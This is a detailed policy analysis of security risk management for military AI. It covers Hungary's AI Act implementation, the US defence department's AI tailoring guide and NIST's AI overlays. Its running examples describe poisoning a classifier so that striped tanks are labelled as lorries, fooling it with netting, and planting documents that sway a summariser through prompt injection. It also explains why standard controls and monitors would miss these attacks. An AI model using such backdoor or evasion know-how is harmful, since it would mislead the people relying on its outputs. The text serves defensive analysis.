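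The Hungarian parliament adopted Act LXXV of 2025, which implements the EU's AI Act, on 21 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Act LXXV of 2025 on the implementation of the European Union Regulation* records that it came into force on 1 December, except for two sections that followed on 2 August 2026. Those sections require a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. The government's bill, Miniszterelnökség's *Az Európai Unió mesterséges intelligenciáról szóló rendeletének magyarországi végrehajtásáról* (2025), covers market surveillance, the bodies that check products, and fines for breaking the AI Act. It takes its definitions from the AI Act and has no clause extending the rules to the armed forces, so it does not apply to military AI that falls outside the AI Act.

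The bill's arrangements are all civilian. The bill creates an AI Council with seats for the central bank, the tax office and the Academy of Arts, among others. The defence ministry has no reserved seat, though the government may name a further body. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Hungary* adds that the new authorities have not yet developed any practice or guidance.

The correct entry in Kassai's table would be "only for non-military uses". The AI Act could apply to a diagnostic tool in an army clinic that also treats civilians, but it does not apply to the brigade's classifier. The error barely affects Kassai's argument, since he had already found that the Hungarian drafts contained no cybersecurity requirements specific to AI and concluded that such requirements must come from general security rules. But it could mislead a security officer into assuming that the maker of a purely military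 model had a legal duty to guard against poisoning.

### Threats, goals and stages

The case for starting from ordinary risk analysis relies on a 2023 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Kassai cites. ENISA argued that AI, despite its peculiarities, is still software, so organisations can adapt established software requirements to it. This is right about the infrastructure layer and access to model files, where adapting the requirements is easy. The argument is weaker for behaviour that comes from training data, where there is no faulty line of code to correct and nobody yet knows how to do some of the necessary work.

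Kassai's method combines lists of threats, security goals and stages in a component's life. For each threat, an analyst asks which goal it would damage and at which stage this could happen. The analyst then assesses severity and likelihood, which Kassai thinks are easier to carry over to AI. The threats come from the decree's list and from a 2020 ENISA report that sorts 74 threats to AI into eight groups. The goals are the three usual security objectives, a fourth that Kassai calls identification and takes from NIS2, and ten more from ENISA. For the stages, he offers several schemes, including the eight stages in the international standard ISO/IEC 5338.

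| List | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Threat groups | malicious activity and abuse; eavesdropping, interception and hijacking; physical attacks; unintentional damage; failures and malfunctions; outages; disasters; legal threats | 8 |
| Goals | confidentiality; integrity; availability; identification; authentication; authorisation; non-repudiation; robustness; trustworthiness; safety; transparency; explainability; accountability; data protection | 14 |
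| Life-cycle stages | inception; design and development; verification and validation; implementation; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; reassessment; withdrawal | 8 |

For the brigade's classifier, an analyst would record the danger that someone poisons the training pictures under the combination of malicious activity, robustness, and design and development. The netting pattern would go under malicious activity, robustness, and operation and monitoring. The two threats need different controls, applied by the contractor in the first case and the brigade in the second. The method's main attraction is that it separates such threats, which a plain list could easily fail to distinguish.

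Some items in the lists overlap. Kassai notes that international standards do not agree on what trustworthiness consists of. The table lists it alongside robustness, safety and transparency, which other schemes treat as parts of it. Identification overlaps with authentication, and the Hungarian act counts authenticity and non-repudiation as parts of integrity. Two analysts could therefore file the same problem under different goals, and each could believe that the other had missed it.

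### Why the list outgrows the analyst

Kassai warns that the number of combinations multiplies with every added parameter, and that manual risk analysis of a complex information system is "practically impossible". He gives no totals, so the figures here are only an illustration. Eight threat groups, 14 goals and eight stages make 8 × 14 × 8 = 896 combinations for a single component, or 21,504 for a force with 24 components. Using ENISA's 74 separate threats instead of the eight groups would give 8,288 combinations for one component and 198,912 for 24.

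If an analyst needs ten minutes to consider a combination and write down the result, one component would take about 149 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Twenty-four components would take 3,584 hours, or about 90 weeks. By then the contractor would have retrained most of the models several times, so the early results would be out of date. "Practically impossible" is therefore a fair description of the work for a whole force, but not for a single component.

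The total of 21,504 combinations treats each component separately, so it also leaves out the kind of failure that Kassai worries about most, in which one system's error spreads to others. If any of 24 components can pass its output to any other, there are 24 × 23 = 552 possible links. One such link carried the false rocket launchers from the brigade's classifier into its intelligence summary. Somebody has to map the links that actually exist before the analysis begins.

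Kassai's remedy is for security staff to keep only the threats, goals and stages that matter for their organisation and the component in question. He says the analysis will not be feasible without this step. Much of the reduction in work comes from analysing what the models share only once. Physical attacks, outages and disasters mostly affect the servers, so one analysis of the infrastructure layer can cover them for every model that runs there. A single analysis can also cover identification, authentication, authorisation and non-repudiation if all the models depend on one log-in service. That leaves five threat groups, ten goals and eight stages for the model itself, or 400 combinations, and moves the other 496 into the shared analysis. If the 24 components also fall into six kinds, each similar enough to analyse together, the total is 496 + 6 × 400 = 2,896 combinations, which take about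 twelve weeks at ten minutes each.

Twelve weeks is manageable, but every cut rests on a judgement that could be wrong. An analyst who has assigned "physical attacks" to the server team may never consider netting over a truck, though it is a physical object too. An agent that logs in to other systems under its own account needs its own analysis of authentication. Two classifiers of the same type may have learned from different pictures, and an enemy may have altered only one set. A brigade might also be tempted to save time by dropping the design and development stages because the contractor handles them, but poisoning happens during those stages.

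Kassai regards an organisation's ability to make these choices as the key question. He recommends a working group of people who have analysed risk in different fields, and wants them to start from existing documents, such as incident reports, audits and the developer's test results. Higher command can coordinate the work where units share resources, so that ten brigades with the same classifier do not each spend weeks on it. He also wants the security class settled as early as possible. If designers build a component for the "basic" class and the army then connects it to a "high" network, one or both may need expensive changes.

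### From goals to controls

Completing the analysis does not by itself protect a system. Kassai concedes that goals such as accountability and explainability contain no implementable controls. A control assessor cannot check that a classifier is "explainable" until someone decides what it must explain, to whom, and how well.

For the brigade, such a decision might require that the duty analyst can call up, within thirty seconds, the part of the photograph that most influenced any given label on the map. The assessor could then pick a hundred labels and count how often this works. For robustness, the requirement might be that the classifier still finds at least 90 of 100 vehicles under the netting patterns that a red team has tried. Both requirements are invented examples, and each measures only part of the property it stands for. The highlighted part of a picture may not be the real reason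 for the label, and the enemy may have a pattern the red team never thought of. But an assessor can test both requirements, repeat the tests after retraining and compare the results.

Kassai cites two frameworks that could help an organisation get this far. The AI Trust Framework and Maturity Model (AI-TMM), by Michael Mylrea and Nikki Robinson, rates an organisation's practice for each goal on three levels. At level 1 the organisation has written down its principles. At level 2 it has indicators and managed processes, and at level 3 it monitors and audits them continuously. A level 1 rating for robustness would show a commander that the force has a policy on it but has never measured it. However, the levels describe how well people manage a goal rather than whether they achieve it, so a unit could reach level 3 by continuously auditing a classifier that the enemy can fool.

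The AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework (AI_TAF), by Eleni Seralidou and colleagues, starts from harm to people. Analysts identify the groups affected and use scenarios to work out how a failure or misuse could hurt them physically, economically or psychologically, and how reversible the harm would be. They then assign controls that prevent, detect or correct each risk, and set thresholds for going ahead or stopping. The thresholds are the most useful addition for a military user, because they allow a named person to turn a discussion of trust into a decision. Analysts must also consider people outside the headquarters, such as civilians on a bus that a classifier has labelled as a troop carrier. Someone still has to choose the threshold values, and a threshold that suits a supply forecast would be reckless for a target list.

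### Whether the existing classes can suffice

Kassai concludes that the protective measures in the existing security classes can meet the requirements of AI systems if specialists add AI-specific clarifications. He declares both hypotheses valid, but calls the conclusion a prediction and recommends a follow-up study in several years. That caution is justified because the study compares documents and tests no system. It also could not compare NATO's equivalent rules, which are classified or unpublished, even though a Hungarian headquarters may have to connect to NATO networks.

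The second hypothesis is also hard to refute as worded. If traditional analysis works "provided" that analysts extend it suitably, any failure can be blamed on an unsuitable extension. At one point Kassai even argues that the hypothesis gains support because the new factors make security management much harder. That seems backwards, since greater difficulty is a reason to doubt that the old method will work.

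The conclusion is nevertheless partly right. The Hungarian procedure of classifying a system, choosing measures, assessing them and having a named person decide works for a model as well as for a database. The catalogue's controls protect the servers, accounts and files around the model, and the act's broad definition of integrity gives security officers a legal reason to ask whether the model's output is fit for use. But Kassai's "clarifications" include most of the difficult work. For the summariser, a clarification could require blocking outgoing messages or an analyst's check, but it could not remove the model's vulnerability to prompt injection.

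In a more demanding test, a red team would attack one component after every measure of the "high" class had been applied to it. If a planted document still changed the intelligence summary, the measures would have failed to secure integrity as the act defines it, and the specialists would know which clarification to write next. The defence authority could request a similar test for a logistics system it supervises. The armed forces would have to order the test for the operational systems that section 3 leaves out.

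## The US Defense Department's guide to authorising AI systems

Kassai left it to specialists to write the AI-specific additions that a control catalogue needs, and the US Department of Defense has written some of them. Its AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide picks the controls that matter most for AI from CNSSI 1253, the instruction that sets out the controls American military systems already use. The guide sorts them by stage of a system's life and by whether they concern the model or the infrastructure layer.

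The guide's first version came out in July 2024. That year, David McKeown, the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team had written an AI overlay that was "a little bit more vague" than its other overlays, but a start. The second version, dated 14 July 2025, is more specific. DoD says the main addition is a set of controls to consider when assessing a model.

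### Permission for the servers, evidence for the model

An authorising official authorises whole systems, and DoD treats a model as part of one. The infrastructure layer therefore goes through all seven steps of the risk framework and needs an authorisation to operate. The model needs no authorisation of its own and goes through a shorter review called Assess Only, which the department also uses for other technology below the level of a system, such as some portable devices.

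In the brigade, the signals staff would take the truck's servers through the framework. Meanwhile, the contractor would train the classifier, scan it for known flaws, test it and collect the results. The contractor's file should show where the model came from, how the contractor trained it, what the scans and security tests found, and how the team handles changes. It should also include a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). The file goes into the servers' authorisation package, a control assessor reviews the whole package, and the authorising official makes one decision.

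This arrangement allows the evidence to be reused when the model moves to another host. If the brigade moved the classifier onto a drone that had its own authorisation, the file would go into the drone's package. If the drone had only passed Assess Only, the files on both the classifier and the drone would go into the package of the larger system they belong to. Weapons that use AI must go through the full framework, and the department's directive on autonomous weapons also applies to them.

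The cloud where the contractor trains the model needs an authorisation even if the brigade leaves it outside its own authorisation boundary. Approval from FedRAMP, the civilian programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, by itself qualifies a service to handle only public information. To handle anything more sensitive, such as the brigade's drone pictures, the provider has to meet additional military controls.

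### Boundaries, connections and inherited controls

An authorisation covers what is inside its boundary, but AI components often depend on data from outside. DoD requires a signed interconnection security agreement for every link between an AI system and a system outside the boundary. The agreement describes the connection, its security requirements and the controls that protect the data.

One purpose of the agreement is to prevent false alarms. Suppose the summariser collects 400 messages from a neighbouring brigade at two o'clock every morning. That brigade's network defenders could easily mistake this for data theft if nobody had told them to expect it. The agreement does not ensure that the messages are accurate. If the neighbouring brigade's classifier has mislabelled a row of trailers, the summariser will still receive the error, even though the link is approved and encrypted.

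Inside the boundary, the model can inherit controls from the servers. The guide says developers should see the weaknesses that assessors found in the infrastructure layer, so that they know what they are inheriting. For example, if the servers' audit log loses a tenth of its entries, the classifier's record of who replaced its model file has the same gap, even if the contractor's paperwork lists auditing as inherited.

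### Weaknesses without a fix

When a scan of the servers finds a serious flaw, DoD expects administrators to fix it before the model goes into use. If they can't, the authorising official can either refuse the authorisation or justify the deployment in the plan of action and describe the remaining risk. A system whose team skipped steps or lacks evidence can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions.

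The guide tells owners to track unmitigated risks in a plan of action and close them. This works for a missing server patch, because someone can install the patch and close the entry. But no patch exists for the summariser's vulnerability to prompt injection, so an accurate plan would keep that entry open for as long as the brigade used the summariser. The plan can record that an analyst checks every claim and that the summariser cannot send messages. If someone closes the entry because of those measures, next year's assessor will find no open weakness to ask about.

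The scans can also miss flaws specific to one AI system. They look mainly for flaws listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register that can include a faulty software library but will not include a netting pattern that defeats one brigade's classifier.

### Reusing another office's evidence

The department hopes to save time through reciprocity, where one office accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Under the guide, the office accepting the results must still check that the evidence is adequate for how it will use the system.

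Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why this saves less than programme managers expect. An authorisation evaluates people, processes and technology together for a particular mission, so another unit that wants the same software for a different mission currently needs a separate one.

For a trained model, some of that repetition is justified. Suppose a brigade in the desert has already approved the classifier. A brigade in the snow can reuse the code scans and supplier records, which are just as valid there, but it has to measure the classifier's error rate again on pictures from its own terrain.

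### Monitoring and disposal

Once a system is in operation, security staff review its controls at least once a year and scan for vulnerabilities whenever they add a model. DoD also wants monitoring to detect junk data sent to sway a model's output. The Chief Digital and AI Officer, who leads the department's AI work, and the system owners still have to decide how often to measure performance and how far it may fall before someone acts.

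An authorising official may even accept the risk of having no monitoring, with a written justification and an exception to policy. This is a large concession, because the component's failures look like normal output. A brigade that has lost its satellite link may be unable to send monitoring data to a distant security centre, but an analyst in the truck can still compare labels with photographs.

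At disposal, the owner must wipe the servers and account for the model's data, its weights (the numbers set by training), the test results and the software packages around it. In a cloud, staff destroy stored data by destroying the encryption keys, which works only if no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Old versions of the brigade's classifier need particular care. An enemy who obtained last year's version could use it to practise evading this year's, since both were probably trained on many of the same pictures.

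### How Appendix B connects attacks to controls

The attacks in the guide's Appendix B come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles it from real attacks and red-team demonstrations. For each of four stages, DoD provides a table of attacks with a general remedy, and a table of controls that has separate columns for the infrastructure layer and the model.

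| Stage | Attacks or risks | Controls and enhancements | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | 1 | 15 | SR-4, provenance |
| Development | 4 | about 200 | SI-7, integrity checks |
| Deployment and use | 23 | about 120 | SI-10, input validation |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 | CA-7, continuous monitoring |

The department's tables, which it calls a mapping, do not connect individual attacks to individual controls. All 23 entries for systems in use, from evasion to model theft, list the same measures: configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. A security officer worried about evasion has to work out which of the roughly 120 controls would help.

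Few of the listed controls would protect against attacks specific to AI. SI-10 (input validation) has the most promising name, but programmers use it to reject malformed data, such as a letter in a date field. It would accept a photograph of a tank under netting because the photograph is valid input. SI-15 (output filtering) might stop a summary that contains a password, but it would not recognise a false claim about artillery. The tables include "injection attacks" without distinguishing prompt injection from the older kind, which can be fixed.

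The two columns help divide the work. For example, provenance is marked only under the model, and physical access control only under the infrastructure layer. But many marks under the model concern people or the surrounding software, such as screening staff and logging out inactive users. In the development table, 34 entries belong to a single control on engineering principles. One is "reduced complexity", and it is hard to see how an assessor would check that in a file of model weights.

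The department took all these controls from the existing catalogue and wrote none specially for AI, though NIST has since begun drafting AI overlays. DoD describes the appendix as a reasonable starting point that does not cover every threat. It is a good checklist for protecting the things around a model, but an officer still has to devise most of the tests for the model's behaviour.

### Rating the brigade's classifier

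CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, whereas NIST's civilian method combines them into one overall rating. In a worked example, a brigade's staff therefore have to give an image classifier three ratings.

They might rate confidentiality as moderate. The photographs reveal which places the drones have been watching, and a stolen model would help the enemy practise evasion, but the photographs soon become outdated and the contractor can replace the model. Integrity deserves a high rating because false labels go straight onto the map, where they can send a convoy down the wrong road or draw fire onto a farm. Availability could be moderate because analysts can label the photographs by eye if the classifier stops, although they will fall behind on a busy day.

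These ratings go into the authorisation package as a recommendation. If the brigade's network was previously rated moderate for integrity, the classifier gives the authorising official a reason to raise that rating to high. The servers would then also need stricter controls, and the signals staff would have to find the money and time for them.

### Following a poisoned image set

Suppose the contractor retrains the classifier for winter on 40,000 labelled photographs from a commercial supplier. An enemy has broken into the supplier's network and added 200 pictures of tanks with a white diagonal stripe, each labelled "lorry". The retrained classifier learns to classify any striped tank as a lorry and handles all other vehicles normally. DoD calls this form of poisoning "data injection". An attacker could also alter pictures or labels already in the set, or tamper with the training process.

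Under SR-4 (provenance), the contractor records where each batch of pictures came from and who has handled it since. This record would expose pictures from an unknown source or from a supplier that could not explain where it got them. Here the record accurately shows a known supplier and an unbroken chain of custody, so the batch passes. The record becomes more useful once somebody discovers the stripe, because it shows which other models were trained on the same batch.

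SI-7 requires integrity checks. The supplier computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and the contractor computes it again on arrival. The check would catch an enemy who swapped pictures in transit or on the contractor's server, but this enemy tampered with them before the supplier computed the hash, so the two strings match. An integrity check can detect only changes made after someone first computed the file's hash. The brigade's later check of the finished model file also passes, because the file is exactly what the contractor built.

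CM-3, change control, requires someone to review, test and approve a change before it takes effect. It would catch an employee who added pictures without permission. Whether it catches the striped tanks depends on how many pictures the reviewers check. One picture in 200 is poisoned, so a reviewer who opens 100 at random has a chance of 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, of seeing at least one poisoned picture. With 600 pictures, which might take a day to check, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. A reviewer who sees a tank labelled "lorry" should notice the mistake. An accuracy test is much less likely to reveal the poisoning, because the test pictures probably contain no striped tanks.

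SI-4, system monitoring, is the last of the four. On the contractor's network, it would catch an intruder copying files at night. On the brigade's network, it could catch a sudden jump in the share of vehicles labelled "lorry", but a handful of striped tanks would not cause one. To find those, somebody has to compare labels with photographs. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 vehicles a day, five of them striped tanks, and an analyst checks 50 labels at random. The chance of finding at least one striped tank is about 23 per cent on the first day and 83 per cent within a week. If the enemy first uses the stripe on the night of an offensive, these checks cannot find it before then.

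All four controls could therefore work as intended and the tanks could still go undetected. The reviewer's 600 pictures and the analyst's 50 labels a day are the most effective steps in this example. Both fit under existing controls, but no one would think of them from the control names alone. A second classifier, trained on another supplier's pictures, would also help, because it would probably label the striped tanks correctly and the disagreement would prompt an analyst to look.

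The four controls also appear at different stages in the guide. SR-4 is in the table for design and purchase. SI-4 is in the tables for development and for deployment and use, but SI-7 and CM-3 are only in the development table. The tables are lists of priorities, so the brigade's system must still have both controls after deployment. The omission is odd, though, because models may keep changing in service, and a brigade that relied on the table might stop checking its model file after delivery. The deployment and use table also omits penetration testing, in which a red team tries to break in.

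### A menu without a minimum

The guide is mostly advice. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk and chooses which of the listed AI controls are appropriate and feasible. But every system still needs an assessment and an authorisation, and owners must record any departure from the standard controls. The guide does not apply retroactively, although the department wants owners of existing systems to consult it at upgrades and annual reviews. Congress has since ordered firmer rules in sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act.

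The department also does not set a pass mark. It states that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which criteria are sufficient, and tells developers to agree with the authorising official on what each checkpoint must establish. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model that orders spare parts does not need the same evidence as one that labels targets. But one official could demand a red-team test with netting for a classifier, another could accept a virus scan for the same classifier, and both could say they had followed the guide. The department could require a short list of tests for every model that feeds a targeting decision and still leave officials plenty of room to judge what else is needed. Only people with a department access card can open the detailed instructions for Assess Only, so outsiders cannot tell how far those instructions fill the gap.

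A more serious problem is that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though they should take performance figures into account. This is reasonable because few security officials are qualified to judge whether a 5 per cent miss rate is acceptable for finding artillery, and the department has testers for that job. Those testers follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

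The division of labour between testers and security assessors works well for ordinary errors and stolen passwords, but badly for attacks whose only symptom is poor performance, which include evasion and much data poisoning. In the winter retraining, the testers see good accuracy on clean pictures, and the security assessor sees an intact file from an approved supplier. Both reports are correct, but neither covers the striped tank. The authorising official is the only person who receives both reports before deciding. The department could keep the division of labour and make that official responsible for asking whether anyone had tested the model's performance under attack.

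### Adding models one at a time

Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The security team performs the Assess Only review, adds the evidence to the package and checks that the model brings no unacceptable risk. The authorising official has the final say and should require a new decision if the system's risk has changed.

This approach is sound for a single model, and requiring a new authorisation after every retraining would be worse. A force with 24 models, each retrained every three months, would need 96 new authorisations a year. Delays can also be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who described critical software fixes going unused while they waited for approval, and who believed software was the reason civilians had died.

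The weakness appears when a team repeats the procedure many times, because each review mainly covers the model being added. Suppose each model still has a 2 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw after review, and that the flaws are independent. The chance that at least one of the brigade's three models is flawed is then about 6 per cent. With 24 models, it is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 per cent. An official might accept the 2 per cent risk at every review without ever being asked to accept the combined risk.

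Connections between models add to the problem. A 25th model could create up to 48 new links by sending its output to each of the other 24 and receiving theirs. The maintenance predictor may look harmless on its own, but its forecasts go into the summary that the commander reads. The rule about a change in risk covers such cases in principle, but somebody has to notice that many small changes have added up to a large one.

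An authorising official could address this by attaching conditions to the original authorisation, for example by requiring a new decision after every fifth new model and whenever one model begins to use another's output. Replacing a model with a retrained version of itself would not count towards the five if it passed the same tests. Such a limit would make the shortcut defensible for a large system, because it would no longer depend on the official remembering what the system looked like at the start.

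### The new construct and continuous authorisation

Two months after the second version of the guide, the department announced the five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the old framework. Its principles include reuse of assessments and a constant state of authorisation. The department had introduced continuous authorisation in 2022. Such an authorisation has no fixed renewal date and lasts as long as monitoring shows that the risk is acceptable. To qualify, a system must show three competencies, including continuous monitoring and active defence against intruders. In July 2025 the department had not yet settled the criteria for AI systems.

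The DoD CIO's official chart of the construct outlines how this would work. High-risk systems undergo penetration testing in the test phase. During onboarding, the organisation that defends the network can admit a system fully, or partially with isolation, new sensors and a further risk review. Once the system is running, dashboards and alerts show its condition, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect it if the risk becomes too high.

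Partial admission could suit the brigade's classifier well. For the first month, its labels might go to an analyst's screen and stay off the shared map. Disconnecting the classifier is harder because it shares servers with the map. If a watch officer cut off the whole system during a march, the brigade would lose the map along with the false labels. The brigade therefore needs a way to switch off one model at a time.

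The dashboards have the same limitation as the scans. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* explains cyber survivability in terms of encryption, multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and incident response. These are sensible measures for servers and accounts, but a dashboard that tracks them would show no problem if the classifier mislabelled tanks as lorries. If a continuous authorisation is to cover the model, the dashboard also has to include the results of the analyst's daily check.

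Practitioners were cautious about how much would change. In AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert says that leaders always announce the end of checklists, and that a process built on controls tends to produce new ones. Magdalena LoGrande of Sigma Defense asks whether the construct is just a new name, and notes that a system can be authorised without being secure. Extending the construct to older systems approved under the previous rules will cost money.

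Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore that the department was already overhauling the framework and the authorisation process, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Shery Thomas, a Navy official, says in the same outlet's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. It is hard to tell whether approvals have become faster, because Carroll looked for baseline figures on how long they take, overall or at each stage, and found none. Her August 2026 brief still describes the process as a major obstacle.

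Carroll proposes a bolder change, in which officials would stop working through the remaining controls as a checklist once a system meets a short list of critical ones. Automated AI red teams would then attack the system throughout its life. This would suit the summariser, because a red team could plant hundreds of false documents a night and count how many changed the summary. It would suit the classifier less well unless the team could also devise physical changes such as paint and netting, and it might never try a white diagonal stripe. Carroll acknowledges that the collected findings would be dangerous if an adversary obtained them, and that people would have to govern and audit the AI red teams.

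### The September 2026 software instruction

The guide has become binding in one area, AI tools that help write the Department of War's proprietary software. The department's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September, allows developers to use such a tool only if its makers followed the AI cybersecurity requirements in the Tailoring Guide and the department has formally authorised it. The supplier must also guarantee by contract that it will not use government data or prompts to train outside models, and must let designated officials audit the tool's use.

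The instruction refers to requirements "as defined in" the guide, but the guide lets each organisation choose its own controls. A supplier could therefore select a handful of them and argue that it had complied. The clause also doesn't specify a version of the guide. The guide appears in the Department of War's *Library*, the department's online list of policy documents, under the new name "DOW AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide", also without a version number. If a later version set a firm minimum, the clause would become much stronger without any change to the instruction.

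The rules for AI-written code are clearer. Developers remain accountable for it and must treat it as unverified input. It goes through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a human must approve any change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If an engineer at the brigade's contractor used an AI assistant to rewrite the program that screens captured documents, a colleague would have to approve the change. If the new code turned out to be faulty, the record would help the team find other code from the same assistant.

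Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, links the limits on what developers may enter into AI tools to fears of leaks from commercial services. The department has reason to hurry, because Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, part of its own advice to software teams, warns that teams are adopting AI assistants and agents faster than anyone is setting rules for these tools.

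The instruction also encourages more reuse of evidence. Software platforms must share machine-readable records of a program's components, origin and security scans, and authorising officials will accept these to avoid repeating assessments. Such records are useful for Assess Only, which the instruction also mentions. They would show the snow-bound brigade that nobody had altered the classifier's file, but the brigade would still have to test the classifier on snow.

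For "each AI-enabled capability", the Department of War requires measurable performance benchmarks, a check before deployment that the capability meets them, and continuous monitoring against them in operation. This requirement could matter more to the brigade than the rules on coding tools. Its wording fits AI capabilities in general better than coding tools alone, and the instruction as a whole applies to nearly all of the department's software. However, the requirement appears in a section on AI in software development, so an office could argue that it covers only coding tools. If it does apply more broadly, the contractor could no longer deliver the winter classifier without a stated error rate and a plan for measuring it in the field. The authorising official would still not be responsible for the error rate, but could refuse to sign if it was missing.

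## Civil standards that extend security controls to AI

The controls in the Pentagon's guide come from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a civilian catalogue. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) describes the remit of the NIST laboratory responsible for the catalogue as federal information "other than national security-related information". Even so, American military systems depend on the catalogue, and Hungary's risk guide follows part of it closely.

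Even if an army wrote its own catalogue of security controls, its suppliers would still work to the civilian one. The firm that supplies the brigade's language model sells mostly to banks, hospitals and offices, so it produces test results and documents in the form those customers want. An army that wanted a different form would have to pay for a second set or go without. Armed forces therefore mostly wait for civil bodies to extend the standards to AI, and any delay in that work delays them too.

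The civil bodies also write for users other than militaries. The Profile's examples of AI that needs securing include systems that forecast demand for restaurants, set insurance premiums and balance loads on power grids. Militaries, unlike restaurants, face enemies who may hang netting on a truck to fool a model.

### What an overlay changes

An overlay is a published set of adjustments to a control catalogue for one kind of technology or use. It can add controls to the standard set, reword a requirement, fill in a blank that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, or add to the explanatory "discussion" under each control. NIST had overlays for industrial control systems and email before it began a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems in 2025.

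In an annotated outline for the first AI overlay, NIST (2026) works through 11 controls as examples and lists 48 more as candidates. Six of the 11 are outside the standard set for a moderate-impact system, so an organisation that followed the overlay would add them to that set. The outline specifies a value left blank in one control and adds discussion to all 11, but it does not reword any requirements. A security officer can use the discussion to interpret a control for a model, but an assessor would have little ground for failing a system whose owner ignored it.

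The outline improves on the Pentagon's tables by labeling each of its 11 controls with the codes of the attacks it is meant to address, taken from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. A security officer worried about evasion can look up its code and find four controls, instead of searching through about 120.

### One control before and after

In the catalogue, RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, requires an organisation to scan its systems for weaknesses, analyse the results and fix genuine problems within a set time. The control leaves the scanning interval blank for the organisation to fill in. The brigade's signals staff might write "every 30 days". If the contractor delivered a retrained classifier two days after a scan, it could run for four weeks before the next one, unless somebody reported a new vulnerability.

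The draft overlay fills in the blank by calling for scans when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline (the programs that prepare the data and train the model), and at intervals based on a risk assessment. The retrained classifier would now trigger a scan on arrival. The new discussion adds that scanning tools may need adapting to model files and to machine learning libraries, which change often.

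This is an improvement for the software around the model. But the organisation still decides which changes are "significant", and NIST does not explain what a scanner should look for in a file of model weights. The outline links RA-5 to two kinds of poisoning, but a scan for known flaws would not find the white stripe that fools the winter classifier.

SA-15(1), quality metrics, could help the brigade more, although NIST changes only the control's discussion section. The catalogue already requires a developer to define quality measures and provide evidence of meeting them. NIST now suggests that these measures include resilience against known types of attack, and adds that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that falls short. The brigade could use this control to require its contractor to pass a netting test, but it would still have to set the pass mark.

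### Which uses the overlays cover

NIST plans an introductory volume on method and four volumes of overlays, which cover five uses: predictive AI, generative AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The brigade would need the generative AI overlay for its summariser, the predictive AI overlay for its classifier and maintenance predictor, and the developer overlay for its contractor.

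The outline illustrates predictive AI with two cases. In the first, a model uses sensor readings to predict equipment failures and draft work orders, which is almost exactly what the brigade's predictor does. In the second, a model screens job applicants. This is the closer match for the classifier because an outsider with an interest in the result supplies the input, as an applicant does by writing the résumé and the enemy does by deciding what the drone sees.

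NIST assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme and that the AI system has a moderate impact rating. The brigade's classifier would probably have a high impact rating for integrity, so its staff would have to start from a stricter set of controls and check that the overlay's advice still fits. NIST plans to revisit the assumption of a moderate rating.

The overlays are also optional, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. The overlays will be mandatory for a military system only if a defence authority orders their use.

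### A late series with a new name

NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the date to between April and June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page has a new title because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The series is now officially COSIS instead of COSAiS.

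In late 2026, a military security officer has 11 worked examples for predictive AI but no draft controls for language models or agents. These components have the least settled defences, and commanders are adopting them quickly. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), its request for information on agent security drew more than 500 responses, which will inform the agent overlay.

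### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays are for people who configure systems, while the Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, is for people who run a whole security programme. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The preliminary draft of December 2025 adds considerations to these outcomes in three focus areas.

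"Secure" covers the protection of an organisation's own AI, including its data and suppliers. For the brigade, this would include the summariser. "Defend" covers the use of AI for cyber defence, for instance to sort thousands of alerts, and the risks of doing so. The brigade would apply it to a model that monitored the network for intruders. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, which for the brigade would include an enemy who used a language model to write a thousand plausible false documents for patrols to find.

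One of the framework's outcomes is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. Under Secure, the draft suggests giving AI systems their own traceable accounts. Under Defend, it notes that AI can flag unusual log-ins and that defensive agents need accounts too. Under Thwart, it states that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

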